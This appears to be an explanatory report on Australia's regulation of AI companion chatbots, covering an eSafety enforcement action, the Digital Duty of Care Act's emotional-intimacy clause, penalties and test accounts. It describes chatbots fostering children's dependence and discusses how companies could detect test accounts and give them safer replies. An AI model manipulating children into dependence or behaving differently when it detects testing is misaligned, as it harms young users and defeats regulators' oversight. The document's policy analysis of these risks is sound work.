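eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* records a third action, dated 6 November 2026, under the Relevant Electronic Services code. The provider had not carried out the required risk assessments and had not given eSafety its risk rating and reasons when asked. eSafety withheld the names of both the provider and the service "on public safety grounds" and did not say what the service does.

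eSafety cited clauses 4.2(a) and 4.2(b) of the code. Clause 4.2(b) requires a risk assessment only from services with a companion chatbot feature, so the service probably had one. Clause 4.2(a) concerns the rest of the service. It does not apply to ordinary messaging, dating and gaming services, because the code already sets their duties without an assessment. The most likely candidate is therefore a less conventional communication service that includes a companion chatbot. This is an inference from the code, and eSafety has not confirmed it.

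If that is right, this was the first action under the codes to involve a companion chatbot. It came two months after the deadline for risk assessments and concerned a missing assessment rather than a harmful conversation. That is a sensible place for eSafety to start, because it can prove without testing any chatbots that a company failed to supply an assessment, and the assessment determines which of the stricter duties apply.

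The list does not name Character.AI, Nomi, Chai or Chub AI, but it does not completely rule out action against one of them, because eSafety withheld several names. The November action is less likely to have concerned any of the four, however, because a standalone companion would normally come under the other code.

eSafety has acted against much larger companies under its standards on unlawful material. It took Telegram to court in July 2026 over pro-terror content, and in August Roblox gave an undertaking about protections for users under 16.

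### What the Digital Duty of Care Act adds

The House of Representatives passed the Digital Duty of Care Bill on 28 October 2026, and Parliament completed its passage on 25 November, as Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026) reported. Like the Expectations, the Act covers how companies run their services, but it carries penalties.

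The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) describes the bill's main parts, which include a duty of care, risk assessments, age checks, tools that give users more control, and ways to complain and resolve disputes. The bill also deals with design features that affect users' behaviour, which could be important for companion chatbots because their makers design them to keep people talking.

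### The clause on emotional intimacy

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, proposed the clause that most directly concerns AI companions. The government accepted her amendment after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that stories of people calling a chatbot their best friend should be "a huge wake up call" for Parliament.

The amendment extended the bill's list of harms to children. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), which relies on a Guardian report, gives the wording the House passed. The clause covers what a chatbot produces or does if it both "simulates emotional intimacy" and "encourages or fosters a child's dependence" "in place of human relationships". The Senate considered the bill afterwards, so the final wording may differ.

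The clause would cover an affectionate chatbot only if it also encouraged or fostered dependence. Some headlines described it more broadly, as a ban on chatbots that create emotional intimacy. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes that the amendment doesn't stop children from using AI chatbots.

A companion chatbot that tells a lonely 13-year-old it loves her and that she doesn't need her friends would probably be covered, while a homework assistant that praises a child's essay would not. Many cases will be harder to judge. If a companion tells a teenager it missed them, and the teenager talks to it for two hours a night but also sees friends every day, the company could argue that the chatbot hadn't replaced the teenager's human relationships.

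The clause applies according to what a chatbot does, so it appears to cover assistants as well as companions. That makes sense because, in eSafety's August survey, far more children had used assistants than companions for personal purposes. It also doesn't seem to require that the company intended to make a child dependent, since a product can foster dependence unintentionally.

Proving a breach could still be difficult. Some children in the survey said that a chatbot had tried to keep them talking or had claimed to be the only one who understood them. Such messages are good evidence that a chatbot encourages dependence. But a regulator can't tell from one conversation whether the chatbot has replaced human relationships, because that depends on the rest of the child's life. The regulator would probably need to show that a service sent such messages to many children, or that its design predictably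 had this effect.

### Penalties, lawsuits and starting dates

Fines can reach 5% of revenue or A$109.2 million, according to Called It's *Australia chatbot liability* (2026). The fixed amount is twice the current maximum of A$54.6 million for breaches of the codes and standards, which matches the government's June plan to double potential penalties, reported in iTnews' *Gov to give eSafety Commissioner stronger powers*. If the higher of the two limits applies, the percentage would matter only for companies with revenue above about A$2.2 billion. None of the four companion companies was close to that size.

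A fine of that size would bankrupt most companion companies, so a court would probably fine a small one much less. Even a modest fine might be hard to collect from a foreign company with no Australian assets. The threat of a fine works best on companies that want to keep their Australian customers.

*Called It* also reports that users can sue AI providers that breach the duty. Under the Expectations, nobody could sue a company merely for failing to take reasonable steps. A family would presumably still have to show that the breach caused their child's injury. The American suits against Character.AI offer little guidance on causation because the parties settled before trial. The new right is also unlikely to help anyone harmed during the period covered by the March report, since new legal duties don't usually apply to past conduct.

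The first powers took effect by early December 2026. Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reports that eSafety can now issue removal and blocking notices for apps and websites used mainly to make fake nude images, and that platforms face higher penalties for ignoring removal notices. Neither change affects ordinary companion chatbots. The duty of care appears to start later, so the codes and standards remain the main binding rules on companions for now.

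### What test accounts could check

The bill also provides for "sock puppet identities", false accounts that pose as ordinary users. The Senate committee discusses them under the heading of research, together with schemes for access to companies' data. This suggests that outside researchers, and perhaps eSafety's own staff, may be able to use them.

For the March report, eSafety relied on what the companies told it, which left a large gap that test accounts could fill. In her November statement, Inman Grant said that regulators need to see more of the systems, processes and outcomes behind online services, according to Telecompaper. A tester could observe outcomes by registering as a 14-year-old, mentioning self-harm in plain words and then in slang, and recording whether the companion offered an Australian helpline.

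Simple tests could have answered several of the questions left open in March. Someone with an Australian internet connection could have looked for explicit companions on Chub AI, which said it had blocked them. A few dozen messages to different Chai characters would have shown whether the service gave people in crisis a phone number or only told them their message was inappropriate.

Testers would also need to measure how often a safeguard fails. If a companion gives a harmful reply in 5% of conversations, 60 independent conversations have about a 95% chance of producing at least one:

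1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

A clean result is harder to interpret. If 100 conversations produce no harmful reply, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, because a service with that rate would pass such a test about one time in 20:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

On a service with thousands of young users, a problem in 3% of conversations would be serious. Testers would also need both long and short conversations, because safeguards tend to weaken as a conversation goes on. Comparing child and adult accounts would show whether a service treats children differently, which ParentsTogether Action's test of Character.AI could not show.

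An official scheme might also protect testers from companies whose terms of use seem to forbid adults from posing as teenagers. A law that expressly allows test accounts would make those terms harder to enforce against authorised testers. Companies could still try to detect the accounts and give them safer replies, so the accounts would need to behave like those of real children.

Testers can't check some of the March findings with a test account, because they can't see what a company trained its models on, how many people work on safety or which of several models wrote a reply.

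Access to companies' data would be more useful for such questions. A researcher with Character.AI's unpublished figures on its classifiers and a sample of conversations could check whether the figures were accurate. Test accounts could then show whether the classifiers worked on new conversations.

### Objections to the Act

The Senate committee examined how clear the standard of care was and how clearly serious harm and harm to children were defined. The chatbot clause also leaves companies unsure what is forbidden, because "emotional intimacy" has no obvious boundary and a child's dependence is hard to measure.

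The best argument for broad wording is that companies could easily get around a precise rule. If the law prohibited a companion from saying "I love you", a company could have it say "I'm yours" instead. The general duty leaves the details to risk assessments and to later decisions by eSafety and the courts. This approach is reasonable for a large company with lawyers, but a small one may have to guess what the clause means until someone is prosecuted or sued.

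Critics called the plan an "Orwellian" system of censorship, according to TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’*. The worry is that companies will remove lawful material to avoid large fines. A companion chatbot might refuse to discuss a teenager's first relationship, or end the conversation when the teenager says they are lonely.

eSafety rejected the warning that the bill would chill free speech and argued that internet companies rely on engagement to make money, as iTnews' *eSafety rejects warning of internet bill chilling free speech* reported in November. The argument seems to be that a company won't remove more than it has to, because it would lose users. That is plausible for companies whose main product is popular content. It is less convincing for teenagers' conversations with chatbots, since a company that earns little from teenagers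 could simply ban them, as Character.AI had already done with chat. For companions, the desire for engagement is also part of what the clause is meant to restrain.

The bill excludes some material from the duty. The committee considered material on public health and harm reduction, material in the public interest and religious material. Such an exclusion could protect honest chatbot advice about drugs or self-harm that an overcautious filter might block. It would give less protection to ordinary conversation about feelings, which doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups.

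The committee also looked at the effects of age checks on privacy and data security. The existing codes require companies to consider whether an age check's effect on privacy is proportionate, and don't require anyone to verify a user's real name. Those safeguards would answer part of the privacy objection if eSafety applies the Act in the same way.

The chatbot clause creates a further privacy problem that better age checks can't solve. To detect dependence, a company might have to track how long a child talks to a companion, what they say about their friends and whether they are becoming more isolated. This could produce a detailed record of the child's emotional life, and Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how such records can become an asset for sale. A company could avoid most of this by changing the product for every young user, such as by stopping companions from asking them to stay or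 claiming to miss them.

Companies will have to pay for risk assessments, age checks and staff, and the committee heard concerns about the burden of the assessments. The cost is likely to be hardest on small companies such as Nomi's owner, which had seven staff. Under the codes, what is reasonable depends partly on a company's size and capacity. The committee also considered cost among the matters relevant to the new duty.

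Some companies will leave Australia rather than pay to comply. Chub AI left before the codes took effect, while JanitorAI stayed and chose to check ages. These departures would mainly affect adults who use the services lawfully. Children may be safer if a companion service leaves than if it stays with a poor age check, unless they reach it through a VPN or switch to one that ignores Australian law.
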